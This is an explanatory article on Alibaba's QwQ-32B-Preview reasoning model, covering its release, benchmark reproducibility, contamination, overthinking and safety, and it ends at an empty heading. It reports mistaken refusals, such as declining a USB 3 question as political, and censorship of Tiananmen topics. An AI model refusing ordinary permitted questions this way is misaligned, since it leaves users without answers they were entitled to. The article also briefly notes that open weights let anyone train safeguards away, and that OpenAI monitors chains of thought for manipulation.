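# QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's open-weight reasoning model of November 2024

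## What the Qwen team released in November 2024

QwQ-32B-Preview is a language model with 32.5 billion parameters. The Qwen team, which develops the Qwen family of models at the Chinese company Alibaba, released it on 27 November 2024. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had publicly demonstrated such a model eleven weeks earlier with o1-preview, but people could use that model only through OpenAI's own services, whereas anyone could download QwQ and run it. The name is short for "Qwen with Questions", and the Qwen team says it is pronounced roughly like "quill".

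### Reasoning models and o1-preview

A language model produces text one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, while an ordinary chat model starts answering immediately. In the chain of thought, the model works through intermediate steps, checks them, and changes its approach when one fails. It computes each new token from all the text so far, so a longer chain puts more computation into the problem. Researchers call this test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

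Researchers could already get models to work step by step before 2024. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source attempt to rebuild o1's methods, identifies OpenAI's innovation as training this ability into the model itself. Earlier techniques drew a chain of thought from an existing model by external means, such as asking for one in the prompt.

OpenAI did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to the good ones. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop approaches that weren't working. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning, and also when the same model spent more time on each question.

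The gains were large where answers are easy to check. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems in a single attempt, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the figures were 73.3% and 50.6%. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks.

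OpenAI did not show users the raw chain of thought, only a summary written by a model. The company wanted to be able to monitor the raw chain for signs of manipulation, for example, and thought this would work only if it did not train the chain to follow policy or please users. It also did not want to show the public a chain without that training. OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" as another reason. A rival who can read the chains can train a model on them, as the developers of *Sky-T1*, a later reasoning model, did with QwQ's.

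QwQ outputs its reasoning as ordinary text that runs straight into the answer. The software developer Simon Willison tried the model on the day it was released. When he asked how many r's are in "strawberry", it produced a long reply that expressed doubt about its count, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered three (Willison, 2024, *QwQ*).

### The parentheses puzzle

Qwen announced the model in a post entitled *QwQ: Reflect Deeply on the Boundaries of the Unknown*, which includes a full transcript of one problem. The task is to add a single pair of parentheses to 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 479 so that the equation becomes true. The model first works out that the left side comes to 141 as it stands. Then it tries groupings, in no obvious order. These are some of them, in the sequence in which they first appear:

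| Grouping | Value |
|---|---|
| (1 + 2) × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 | 143 |
| 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × (5 + 6) × 7 + 8 × 9 | 387 |
| 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × (7 + 8) × 9 | 837 |
| 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9) | 275 |
| 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × (7 + 8 × 9) | 501 |
| 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × (5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9) | 483 |
| 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6) × 7 + 8 × 9 | 479 |

The model tries the grouping that gives 275 three times, redoing the whole sum each time (3 + 20 + 42 + 72 = 137, 2 × 137 = 274, 274 + 1 = 275). It doesn't note the repetition until the end of the third attempt, when it writes "Same as before." It also proposes groupings with more than one pair of parentheses, which the puzzle rules out. It notes this error once and restates the rule, but a little later breaks it again and gets 1309. Several times it raises the idea of exploiting a subtraction or a division, though the equation contains neither.

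The model finds the solution soon after the near miss at 483. Inside the parentheses, 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 is 29; then 2 × 29 × 7 is 406, and adding 1 and 72 gives 479. The model repeats the calculation to check it before giving its final answer.

A pair of parentheses around two or more of the nine numbers can go in 36 places, and only one gives 479. Checking them in order would take at most 36 calculations. QwQ wrote down twenty groupings, of which four were repeats and three broke the rule, so it found the answer on its thirteenth distinct valid attempt. Its arithmetic was correct throughout. All the wasted effort was in the search, which used trial and error with checking but no reliable record of what had already failed. The Qwen team chose this example, and a single success doesn't show how often the model repeats itself without ever reaching an answer.

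### The download

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model has open weights if anyone may download and run them, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. A model is fully open source only if the developer also publishes enough of the data, code and method for an outsider to study how the model was made and try to rebuild it.

By that standard QwQ is only an open-weight model. *Sky-T1* includes a table of what various reasoning projects had published, which lists QwQ's weights as available but not its data, code or technical report. (For o1, it lists none of the four as available.) *Sky-T1* still calls QwQ "an open-source model" in its text, as did much of the press, so the label doesn't reliably indicate what a project has released.

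Qwen released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, modify and redistribute it, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence and its notices. Because the weights are open, Alibaba cannot switch off the copies that people already have. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its API, and outsiders have no copy to fall back on because that model's weights are closed, according to Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page.

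The technical details are in Qwen's model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, a documentation page that the team created on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 27 November. The card lists the starting point as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that the team had already tuned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The successor that Qwen released in March 2025 has a nearly identical name, QwQ-32B, but its card, *QwQ-32B*, lists plain Qwen2.5-32B as its base. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same basic architecture for the parent model as the card does for QwQ, with 64 layers. Qwen trained the Qwen2.5 series on 18 trillion tokens of text, so QwQ had already learned from a broad range of text before the team trained it to reason at length.

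QwQ has a context length of 32,768 tokens, which must hold the question, the chain of thought and the answer. The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* gave this as 32,000 words, which is too high because many words take more than one token. The parent model can take in about four times as much text but writes at most 8,192 tokens at a time. Output length matters more than input length for QwQ because it writes out its reasoning before answering.

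The seventeen weight files that Qwen uploaded total about 65.5 GB, close to the 65 GB that 32.5 billion parameters need at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. That is too much for most personal computers. Storing each parameter less precisely makes the files smaller, at some risk to quality. Ollama, a program that runs models on personal machines, has a compressed copy, *qwq:32b-preview-q4_K_M*, that takes up 20 GB, or just under five bits per parameter.

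A 20 GB model fits on a good laptop. Willison (2025), in *Mistral Small 3*, counted a Qwen model of this size among his favourites to run on his own laptop, and called about 20 GB a great trade-off between memory use and usefulness. Beyond the weights, a running model needs memory for the text it is working on, and this grows with the chain of thought. QwQ can also be slow to answer. When Willison asked it for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, it wrote for 227 seconds before producing one.

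### What Qwen did not publish

The Qwen team released QwQ without a research paper, as ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024) pointed out, and did not publish the training data or recipe. Under "Training Stage", the model card lists only "Pretraining & Post-training", which describes practically every chat model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, which followed in December, mentions QwQ only as one of several specialised models that Qwen2.5 helped to train.

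Qwen ends the announcement by listing the areas its research covers, which is the closest it comes to hinting at what went into QwQ. It does not say which of those areas, if any, contributed to the model.

One technique is the process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. A developer can use the scores during training or to choose between lines of reasoning while the main model works on a problem. Skywork, a team at the Chinese company Kunlun, released two such models the same month, so the technique was in use at the time.

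Another is critique by language models, in which a model checks its own or another's solution for errors. Even a crude version can help. In *Marco-o1*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2024) added a sentence to the end of each train of thought telling their model that it might have made mistakes and should rethink from scratch. The model then solved about half of the difficult problems it had first got wrong.

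Qwen also names reinforcement learning with system feedback. The post does not define the phrase, but it most likely means that something outside the model, such as a program that runs its code, checks whether each attempt worked, and training then favours the successful ones. The team had the tools for this. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, it ran generated code against automated tests to select training examples for Qwen2.5, and also used a critic model and reinforcement learning. QwQ's training plausibly drew on the same tools, but that is a guess. An outsider who wanted to reproduce QwQ in November 2024 had only the finished weights and a list of topics to go on.

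### The four benchmarks

Qwen published the model's results on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. It said the results were close to those of o1-preview.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a fifteen-question contest for the strongest American high-school students and a qualifier for the national olympiad. MATH-500 consists of 500 test problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics problems. GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. The announcement describes them as "grade school level", evidently by mistake. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write programs that solve given problems.

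Two of the four benchmarks, GPQA and AIME, are now of little use for comparing the best models, though in late 2024 top scores on both were still well below the maximum. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists top scores of 97% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, and 100% on a mock version of AIME.

### Was it the first?

Alibaba and others had already released models like o1 that anyone could download under a permissive licence, so some press reports were literally wrong to call QwQ the first.

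Yichao Ji had released Steiner-preview, a personal project inspired by o1, in October 2024. Ji trained the model with reinforcement learning to explore and backtrack, and used the Apache 2.0 licence. The downloadable version starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as QwQ does. Ji acknowledged in *Steiner-preview* that the model did not match o1, and that making it reason for longer did not improve its results and lowered them on some tests. It scored 53.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with the 73.3% OpenAI had reported for o1-preview.

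Next came Marco-o1, from a different part of Alibaba, Alibaba International Digital Commerce. The project log of *Marco-o1* (2024) dates the first version to 13 November, two weeks before QwQ, and the licence is again Apache 2.0. The team made the model, which is much smaller than QwQ, by further training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 60,000 examples, many of them worked solutions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that it showed o1-like reasoning but fell short of o1's performance. Its earlier release also undercuts The Decoder's description of QwQ as the second reasoning model from China, after one from DeepSeek.

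Skywork o1 Open, which appeared at about the same time as QwQ, is a weaker counterexample. Anyone could download it, but Skywork released it under its own community licence, with conditions for commercial users.

More narrowly, QwQ was the first of these downloadable models under a standard permissive licence whose developers reported results close to o1-preview's. Ji and the Marco-o1 team had both said plainly that their models had not yet reached that level.

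## How the benchmark scores held up

Qwen's claim that QwQ came close to o1-preview rests on one score on each of four benchmarks. The announcement gives no test settings, such as how many times the model attempted each problem, or which year's AIME and which LiveCodeBench problems Qwen used. The table compares the scores (in per cent) with those of o1-preview and o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released at the same time.

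| Benchmark | QwQ-32B-Preview | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.0 | 44.6 | 63.6 or 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 90.6 | 85.5 | 90.0 |
| GPQA | 65.2 | 73.3 | 60.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 53.6 | 53.8 |

The o1-preview scores come from OpenAI or from *START* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which lists them as official. The o1-mini scores on GPQA and LiveCodeBench come from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Later papers differ on the o1-mini AIME score they attribute to OpenAI. *START* gives 63.6%, and *Enhancing Math Reasoning in Small-sized LLMs via Preview Difficulty-Aware Intervention* (2025) gives 70.0%.

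The Decoder reported that QwQ "appears to match and sometimes outperform" OpenAI's latest models. In Qwen's own results, QwQ beat o1-preview in mathematics but trailed it in science and coding. On AIME, QwQ solved 15 of 30 problems, fewer than o1-mini, whose reported score is either 19 or 21.

### Who repeated the tests

Because the weights were open, other groups could run the model. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on MATH-500, and *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on AIME and GPQA. The two groups share many members, and both are centred on Tencent's AI lab. DeepSeek and NovaSky, the Berkeley team behind *Sky-T1*, both published QwQ's scores alongside those of their own models. Li and colleagues did the same, but they worked at Alibaba, so their scores are not an outside check.

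| Tester | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, as announced | 50.0 | 90.6 | 65.2 (subset not stated) | 50.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | – | 93.0 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues, first evaluation | 46.7 | – | 59.6 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, average of 32 answers | 38.3 | – | 57.6 | – |
| NovaSky | 50.0 | 85.4, later 92.2 | 52.5 | by difficulty only |
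| DeepSeek | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 50.0 | 90.6 | 58.1 | 41.4 |

### AIME

The AIME consists of two exams a year with fifteen problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI's 44.6% for o1-preview equals 13.4 problems, which must be an average over several runs because the score from a single run is a whole number of problems. QwQ's lead over o1-preview was 1.6 problems.

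That lead is very small for a test this short. If a model solves a share p of N problems, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/N). *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) also uses this formula, in squared form, for contest results. For 15 out of 30, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. Two standard errors either way gives a range from 32% to 68%, which includes o1-preview's score and the lower of the two figures for o1-mini.

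The 9 points mix two sources of chance. A different set of thirty problems might have suited the model better or worse, which can be called problem noise. The model may also solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, which is run noise. If pᵢ is the chance of solving problem i, and p is the average of these chances, the squared standard error of a single run splits neatly:

p(1 − p)/N = variance of pᵢ / N + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N

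The first term is problem noise and the second is run noise. Averaging over many runs reduces run noise but not problem noise. Only run noise matters if the question is just which of two models did better on these thirty problems.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores vary between runs. The researchers gave nine small reasoning models the same problems twenty times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and AIME 2024 was among the benchmarks that varied most. In a later set of ten-run tests, four models that averaged close to 50% on AIME 2024 had standard deviations between 4.6 and 8.9 points. The researchers recommend at least ten runs for a test the size of AIME 2024.

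QwQ was not among those models, but the results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of its run noise. QwQ solved 38.3% of the AIME problems on an average attempt, 53.7% at least once in four attempts and 62.7% at least once in sixteen. It almost never solved the remaining problems, more than a third of the total, so they add hardly any noise. These figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 7 points for a single run. QwQ's 5.4-point lead over o1-preview is therefore no evidence that it was the better model.

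Run noise is a weaker explanation for the gap between 38.3% and Qwen's 50.0%, which is about two standard deviations or more. A difference in method is more likely. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and got exactly Qwen's scores on both mathematics tests. Wang and colleagues got their average by sampling, in which the model draws each token at random according to its probability. Qwen probably used greedy decoding too. If so, the repeated 50.0% shows that Qwen reported its result correctly, but it comes from nearly identical runs and is weak evidence of the model's average score.

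DeepSeek's result complicates this, because its standard method was also sampling, at nearly the same settings, yet it published 50.0% for a single attempt and 60.0% for the most common of 64 answers. Wang and colleagues got only 44.6% from a similar vote over sixteen answers. DeepSeek may have taken the single-attempt figure from Qwen, or the two set-ups may have differed in something else, such as the prompt. Hardware can also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

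Contamination may also have affected the scores, meaning that the test problems, or information about them, influenced the training. The AIME 2024 problems had been public for months when QwQ came out. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination on AIME 2024 among leading models, especially QwQ, which scored far above what they expected. They interpreted this as "extreme contamination".

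The 2025 contest took place in February 2025, after QwQ's release, so its problems could not have been in the training data. Li and colleagues measured 40.0% on it, which is 10 points, or three problems, lower than on the 2024 contest. The four models near 50% in the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues fell by 12 to 13 points between the same two contests, which suggests that the 2025 problems were harder. But those models also descend from Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the same exposure to the 2024 problems, so the comparison doesn't rule out that such exposure raised QwQ's 2024 score.

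The AIME score can be reproduced under some settings but is well above the average score under others. It can fairly be read as showing that the model is about level with o1-preview, but not that it is better.

### MATH-500

Of Qwen's reported scores, the 90.6% on MATH-500 held up best. Chen and colleagues measured 93.0%, or 465 correct answers against Qwen's 453. With 500 problems, the standard error at 90.6% is only 1.3 points.

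The one low result came from NovaSky, which first published 85.4% and later 92.2%. QwQ's weights were the same throughout, so the change must have come from the testing. Sky-T1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the other two downloadable models in the table, also gained 4.0 and 5.2 points, while o1-preview stayed at 81.4%. Test settings alone can therefore move a score by more than the 5.1 points that separated QwQ from o1-preview in the official figures, but QwQ scored higher than o1-preview in both sets of NovaSky's results.

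It is less clear how much of that ability would carry over to unfamiliar problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models could often reconstruct the ends of problems from older mathematics tests, while one of Meta's Llama models almost never could. The paper takes this as a sign that Qwen2.5's training data included problems from those tests. The paper did not test QwQ, but QwQ was built on a Qwen2.5 model and would have kept much of what that model had memorised.

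### GPQA

Every repeat of the science test gave a lower score than the 65.2% Qwen announced. Results on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that most testers use, range from 52.5% to 59.6%. All the testers used the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the shortfall. Random variation between runs is at most about 3.5 points on 198 questions, and the average over 32 answers, which largely removes that variation, was 57.6%.

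Qwen may have used a different set of questions. Its announcement says only "GPQA", and 65.2% could be either 129 correct answers out of the 198 in Diamond or 292 out of the 448 in the main set. Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as having 448 questions, but they evidently tested on Diamond, because their 58.1% matches 115 correct answers out of 198 and no whole number out of 448. If Qwen used the main set, its score isn't directly comparable with o1-preview's 73.3%, which is for Diamond.

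QwQ trailed o1-preview by about 16 points on GPQA Diamond when scores were averaged over 32 answers, twice the gap in Qwen's figures. It also scored slightly below o1-mini, whereas Qwen's figures had put it ahead. QwQ was weakest in chemistry, where Li and colleagues measured 41.9%, compared with 73.8% in physics and 68.4% in biology.

Some users got much lower scores on GPQA. In the Hugging Face thread *Can't reproduce the evaluation result of GPQA dataset*, Rinn000 reported results far below 60%, and another user got 37%. These reports are weak evidence because they don't include full settings or the model's answers. A marking program has to find each answer in the text before scoring it, often by looking for a letter in a box. If QwQ answered 58% of the questions correctly, a program that failed to read a little over a third of its answers would report 37%. Balunovic and colleagues check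 suspicious outputs by hand for this reason. A user in the thread asked whether Qwen had used greedy decoding or sampling, but the thread contains no reply from the team.

### LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench draws on dated programming problems, so a score means little without the date range of the problems used. Li and colleagues measured 41.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview on 112 problems from August to November 2024. DeepSeek measured 41.9% on problems from August 2024 to January 2025. Qwen reported 50.0% without giving dates.

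The mix of difficulty could account for the whole difference. NovaSky measured QwQ at 90.7% on easy problems, 56.3% on medium ones and 17.1% on hard ones. A model with those scores would get 54.7% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 45.3% if half the problems were hard and a quarter each were easy and medium.

NovaSky's figures also offer the best comparison with o1-preview, which scored 92.9%, 54.9% and 16.3%, within about two points of QwQ at every level. None of these groups reproduced the 50.0% score, but NovaSky's results give some support to the broader claim that QwQ could program about as well as o1-preview.

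One user reported on Hugging Face that they could get only 35 to 38 on LiveCodeBench, using problems from August to the start of November. Another user, survivi, found in *Evaluation Details of QwQ-32B-Preview on LiveCodeBench Benchmark* that QwQ often failed to output its code as instructed, a problem they hadn't had with other models. The usual test prompt asks for the final program in a marked code block, so a correct program in the wrong place may count as a failure. These formatting errors are a plausible cause of the low scores, but they are also a weakness for anyone who wants to use the model inside other software.

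### Where these tests stand in 2026

A score of 50% on AIME was competitive in November 2024 but is now far behind. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on that year's contest, and it scored 95.0%. They already considered MATH largely saturated and AIME 2024 close to it. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, lists 97.9% on MATH-500 for o1, the full model that followed o1-preview. In March 2025, Li and colleagues listed 75.6% on LiveCodeBench for OpenAI's o3-mini at its low setting.

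Researchers still use several of these tests to compare training methods. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, uses AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses AIME 2025 along with 33 problems from a February 2026 contest, so that models trained before the contest cannot have seen those 33.

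## The admitted limitations and what researchers measured

Qwen's model card lists four limitations. The model may mix languages, it may reason in circles without reaching an answer, its safety measures need strengthening, and it is weaker outside mathematics and coding, for example in common sense and nuanced language. Qwen reworded the list several times. In the earliest version, it called the circular reasoning "Endless Repetition" and said it had optimised the model only for reasoning tasks such as code and mathematics. Qwen later warned that the model might produce biased or harmful text and could be manipulated by hostile prompts. It then removed those warnings, along with an admission that the model was inconsistent at multi-step deduction.

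### Language mixing

Willison asked QwQ in English for a pelican on a bicycle, but it replied in Simplified Chinese. Other users had similar trouble, and one opened a Hugging Face thread titled "Adds Chinese characters to responses".

In mathematics, switches from Chinese to English are far more common. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that QwQ mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems, averaging about seven switches per problem. The figure for English prompts was 0.6%. Qwen's earlier statement that the model "may occasionally" mix languages was fair for English mathematics but a serious understatement for Chinese.

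Some of these switches are trivial, such as an English "Final answer" at the end of a Chinese solution. Mixing languages also doesn't necessarily make the reasoning worse. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), a later study of reasoning models, found that more fluent switching went with lower scores on reasoning tasks, so a chain of thought that reads smoothly isn't necessarily a better one. The practical drawback is that readers can check a mixed chain only if they know both languages.

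### Overthinking

Qwen's warning about circular reasoning covers several kinds of wasted tokens, which researchers could count because QwQ displays its whole chain of thought. Chen and colleagues studied overthinking, in which a model keeps generating tokens after it has reached the correct answer. They asked QwQ "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" and got 901 tokens containing 13 solutions, each ending in 5. The first took 39 tokens. After that the model split the sum into smaller steps, counted objects, checked by subtraction, tried algebra, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. The 13 solutions used only seven distinct methods.

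The researchers measured this waste with a score they call outcome efficiency:

outcome efficiency = (1/N) × Σ σᵢ × (T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here N is the number of problems, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in the model's response to problem i, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. The factor σᵢ is 1 if a correct answer appears anywhere in the response and 0 if not. For 2 plus 3, the score is 39/901, or 4.3%.

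| Test | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Outcome efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV (elementary school problems) | 96.9 | 742 | 41.9 |
| MATH-500 | 93.0 | 2,408 | 52.3 |
| GPQA | 59.6 | 3,228 | 51.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 9,481 | 38.4 |

A problem that the model never solves scores zero, so the low AIME score mostly reflects unsolved problems rather than unnecessary text after a correct answer. Dividing each score by the model's accuracy gives a rough estimate for the solved problems alone. By that estimate, the first correct answer came about 43% of the way through the response on ASDIV and about 82% of the way through on AIME, though the AIME figure would be lower if the model often found the right answer and then dropped it. QwQ therefore overthinks mainly on easy problems. On MATH-500, it also wrote more solutions for easier problems, averaging 3.7 at the two easiest levels and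 3.0 at the two hardest.

Chen and colleagues then retrained QwQ on shortened versions of its own answers. They drew ten answers to each training problem, discarded the wrong ones, and cut off each remaining answer after the second solution that reached the right result. They then trained the model to prefer these shortened answers to the longest ones. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.0% to 92.8%, a difference of one problem. The paper gives the reduction in tokens as 48.6%, which matches the result on ASDIV, but its table for MATH-500 shows a fall from 2,408 tokens to 1,331, or 44.7%.

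Keeping only the first correct solution cut the average to 1,016 tokens but lowered accuracy to 91.0%. A single check may therefore be useful, though the difference in accuracy is only nine problems out of 500. On AIME, the retrained model used 46% fewer tokens and solved one fewer problem out of 30.

### Underthinking

Wang and colleagues found a different fault, underthinking, on hard problems. A model underthinks when it drops a promising line of reasoning too early and switches to another. In one example, a problem with two equations that resemble those of ellipses, QwQ began with an approach that could have led to the answer but left it after 411 tokens. It went through 25 lines of reasoning in all, wrote 7,681 tokens and ended with a guess.

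Their underthinking score looks only at wrong answers:

underthinking score = (1/N) × Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

N is now the number of wrong answers, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first line of reasoning that could have led to the correct answer. A response with no such line scores zero, because the model had nothing promising to abandon. The ellipse example scores 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946. QwQ's wrong answers on AIME 2024 averaged 0.65.

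More than 70% of the wrong answers from the models tested contained at least one correct line of reasoning. This figure is less reliable than it seems, because Wang and colleagues used two other language models to judge each line, and in a trial these models marked 18% of 55 incorrect lines as correct. If such errors were independent, a response made up of six incorrect lines would have a 70% chance of having at least one marked correct.

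An experiment that changed the model's behaviour provides better evidence. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, which it converts into a probability. Wang and colleagues didn't retrain the model, but subtracted 3 from the scores of words that signal a switch of approach, such as "alternatively", during the first 600 tokens of each line of reasoning. This divides the odds of such a word by about 20 (e³) without ruling it out.

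With the penalty on switching words, QwQ's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, and its accuracy with a majority vote over sixteen answers rose from 44.6% to 53.9%. At least some of its wrong answers therefore came from switching approaches too soon rather than from a lack of ability. The gains were much smaller on GPQA Diamond (1.5 points) and the hardest MATH-500 problems (0.6 points), even though the penalty removed about two thirds of the switching words on GPQA and only about one in seven on AIME. Switching less therefore does not by itself make a model more accurate, and on science questions the model may often lack the knowledge it needs.

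### Self-correction

In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how well QwQ and several other models catch their own mistakes, as reasoning models are supposed to do. They first sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest but no more likely to be correct. When a model answered the same question both correctly and incorrectly, its correct answers were shorter on average.

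Comparing answers to the same question rules out the explanation that hard questions produce both longer answers and more errors. It doesn't prove that length causes the errors, since a model that has gone wrong may get stuck and write more.

Zeng and colleagues therefore made the models continue after finishing an AIME solution. They removed the final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model generate more text, repeating this for 40 steps. QwQ's accuracy fell steadily because it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. It corrected fewer than 10% of its errors and kept its original wrong answer in only 32% of cases, so it usually replaced one wrong answer with another. The experiment is somewhat artificial, since it forces the model to continue after it has stopped, but it tests directly whether extra reflection helps.

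With the same number of tokens, separate attempts gave better results. On ninety AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, QwQ scored 41.8% with two attempts, too few for a majority vote to have any effect, and 51.3% with a majority vote over sixteen. Zeng and colleagues also proposed a vote that favours shorter answers. It helped some of the other models, but QwQ scored no higher with it than with an ordinary majority vote.

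### Does more thinking give better answers?

QwQ can think too much, give up too early and revise too readily, but these faults arise in different situations. On an easy problem, its first solution is usually right, so nearly everything after it is unnecessary. On a hard one, it may leave several approaches unfinished and produce a long wrong answer that explores none of them in depth. Once it has an answer, further revision can introduce errors as well as fix them. A plausible common cause is that QwQ is poor at judging whether its current line of reasoning is right, so it can't reliably tell when to stop, persist or change course.

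A little arithmetic shows why revision can backfire. Suppose a share p of a model's answers is right, and that a revision corrects a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share w of the right ones. Accuracy after the revision is

p(1 − w) + (1 − p)r

so it rises only if (1 − p)r is greater than pw. If 97% of answers are already right, correcting half of the errors adds 1.5 points, and spoiling just 2% of the right answers more than cancels that. If 40% are right and a revision corrects 5% of the errors, it does harm as soon as it spoils more than 7.5% of the right answers.

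Long reasoning can still be useful. In tests by Chen and colleagues, QwQ solved twice as many AIME problems as Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a larger conventional model specialised in mathematics, while writing about eight times as much. Zeng and colleagues found that a limit below about 16,000 tokens lowered QwQ's AIME accuracy, but raising the limit further improved it little. OpenAI's finding that o1 became more accurate with more time may well be right for o1. For QwQ, the evidence supports allowing enough tokens to finish a hard problem, and making several independent attempts if accuracy matters, but it does not support the idea that longer chains of reasoning are better.

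Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, found a similar pattern when they compared newer models with thinking mode on and off. For a large Qwen3 model, thinking added less than 3 points on the easiest arithmetic problems and about 17 on a harder set. They concluded that thinking is worthwhile only in a "narrow middle ground" between trivial tasks and those beyond a model's abilities. Their own results suggest that this is too pessimistic about hard tasks, since thinking raised accuracy from 9% to 45% on the most difficult date calculations.

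### Safety

There is little independent evidence on the preview's safety. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a test of how models handle harmful requests over several turns of conversation, includes a "newly released QwQ-32B", which may be the March 2025 successor rather than the preview. That model scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on five of six dimensions, at both recognising and handling unsafe content. Because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is a smaller model, the comparison can't show whether training a model to reason at length made it safer or less safe.

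Work on other reasoning models suggests that Qwen was right to list safety as a separate problem. *SafeChain* (2025) found that the length of the thinking affected safety in DeepSeek's R1 family. Further training on safe answers that included a chain of thought made the models safer while preserving their skill in mathematics and coding. Because QwQ's weights are open, anyone with enough computing power could try such training on it or train its safeguards away.

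### Politically sensitive topics

Qwen's list of limitations doesn't include political censorship. Chinese rules require models released in the country to uphold "socialist values", and Indie Hackers' *Alibaba drops reasoning model to rival OpenAI's o1* reports that Alibaba trained QwQ not to answer questions that could be considered political. In one anecdote, an early user asked about the signal frequency of USB 3, a standard for computer cables, and got an apology that the model could not answer questions involving politics. This doesn't show how often such mistaken refusals happened.

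Earlier and later Qwen products behaved similarly. In June 2024, Willison (2024) described tests of Qwen2 by Leonard Lin in which the wording of a question changed the answer. The model replied that Taiwan had never been a country when asked about its political status, but described a self-governed entity when asked simply to tell Lin about Taiwan. Asianet Newsable's *Alibaba’s AI Chatbot Seemingly Admits Its Cloud Poses Potential Risks* (2025) reported tests in which Alibaba's Qwen app refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings but acknowledged that Alibaba's cloud service could pose a security risk to some Western companies.

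Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* summarises research by the China Media Project in which Qwen's English answers steered the conversation more than its answers in other languages did, using phrases that resembled foreign ministry statements. Users may not recognise such answers as censored, because this is harder to notice than a refusal.

### Common sense and nuanced language

The evidence for this weakness is mostly indirect. The weakness fits Qwen's early statement that the team had optimised QwQ only for reasoning tasks such as code and mathematics. A user on Hugging Face reported that the model wrongly answered the same "strawberry" question it had answered correctly for Willison.

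Longer reasoning may not help much with such tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines how reasoning models handle questions about what other people know or believe. Longer deliberation was associated with failure on these questions, partly because ambiguity led the models to keep widening their search and to correct themselves unhelpfully. They also tended to work backwards from the multiple-choice options to a justification. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem.

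### Newer models

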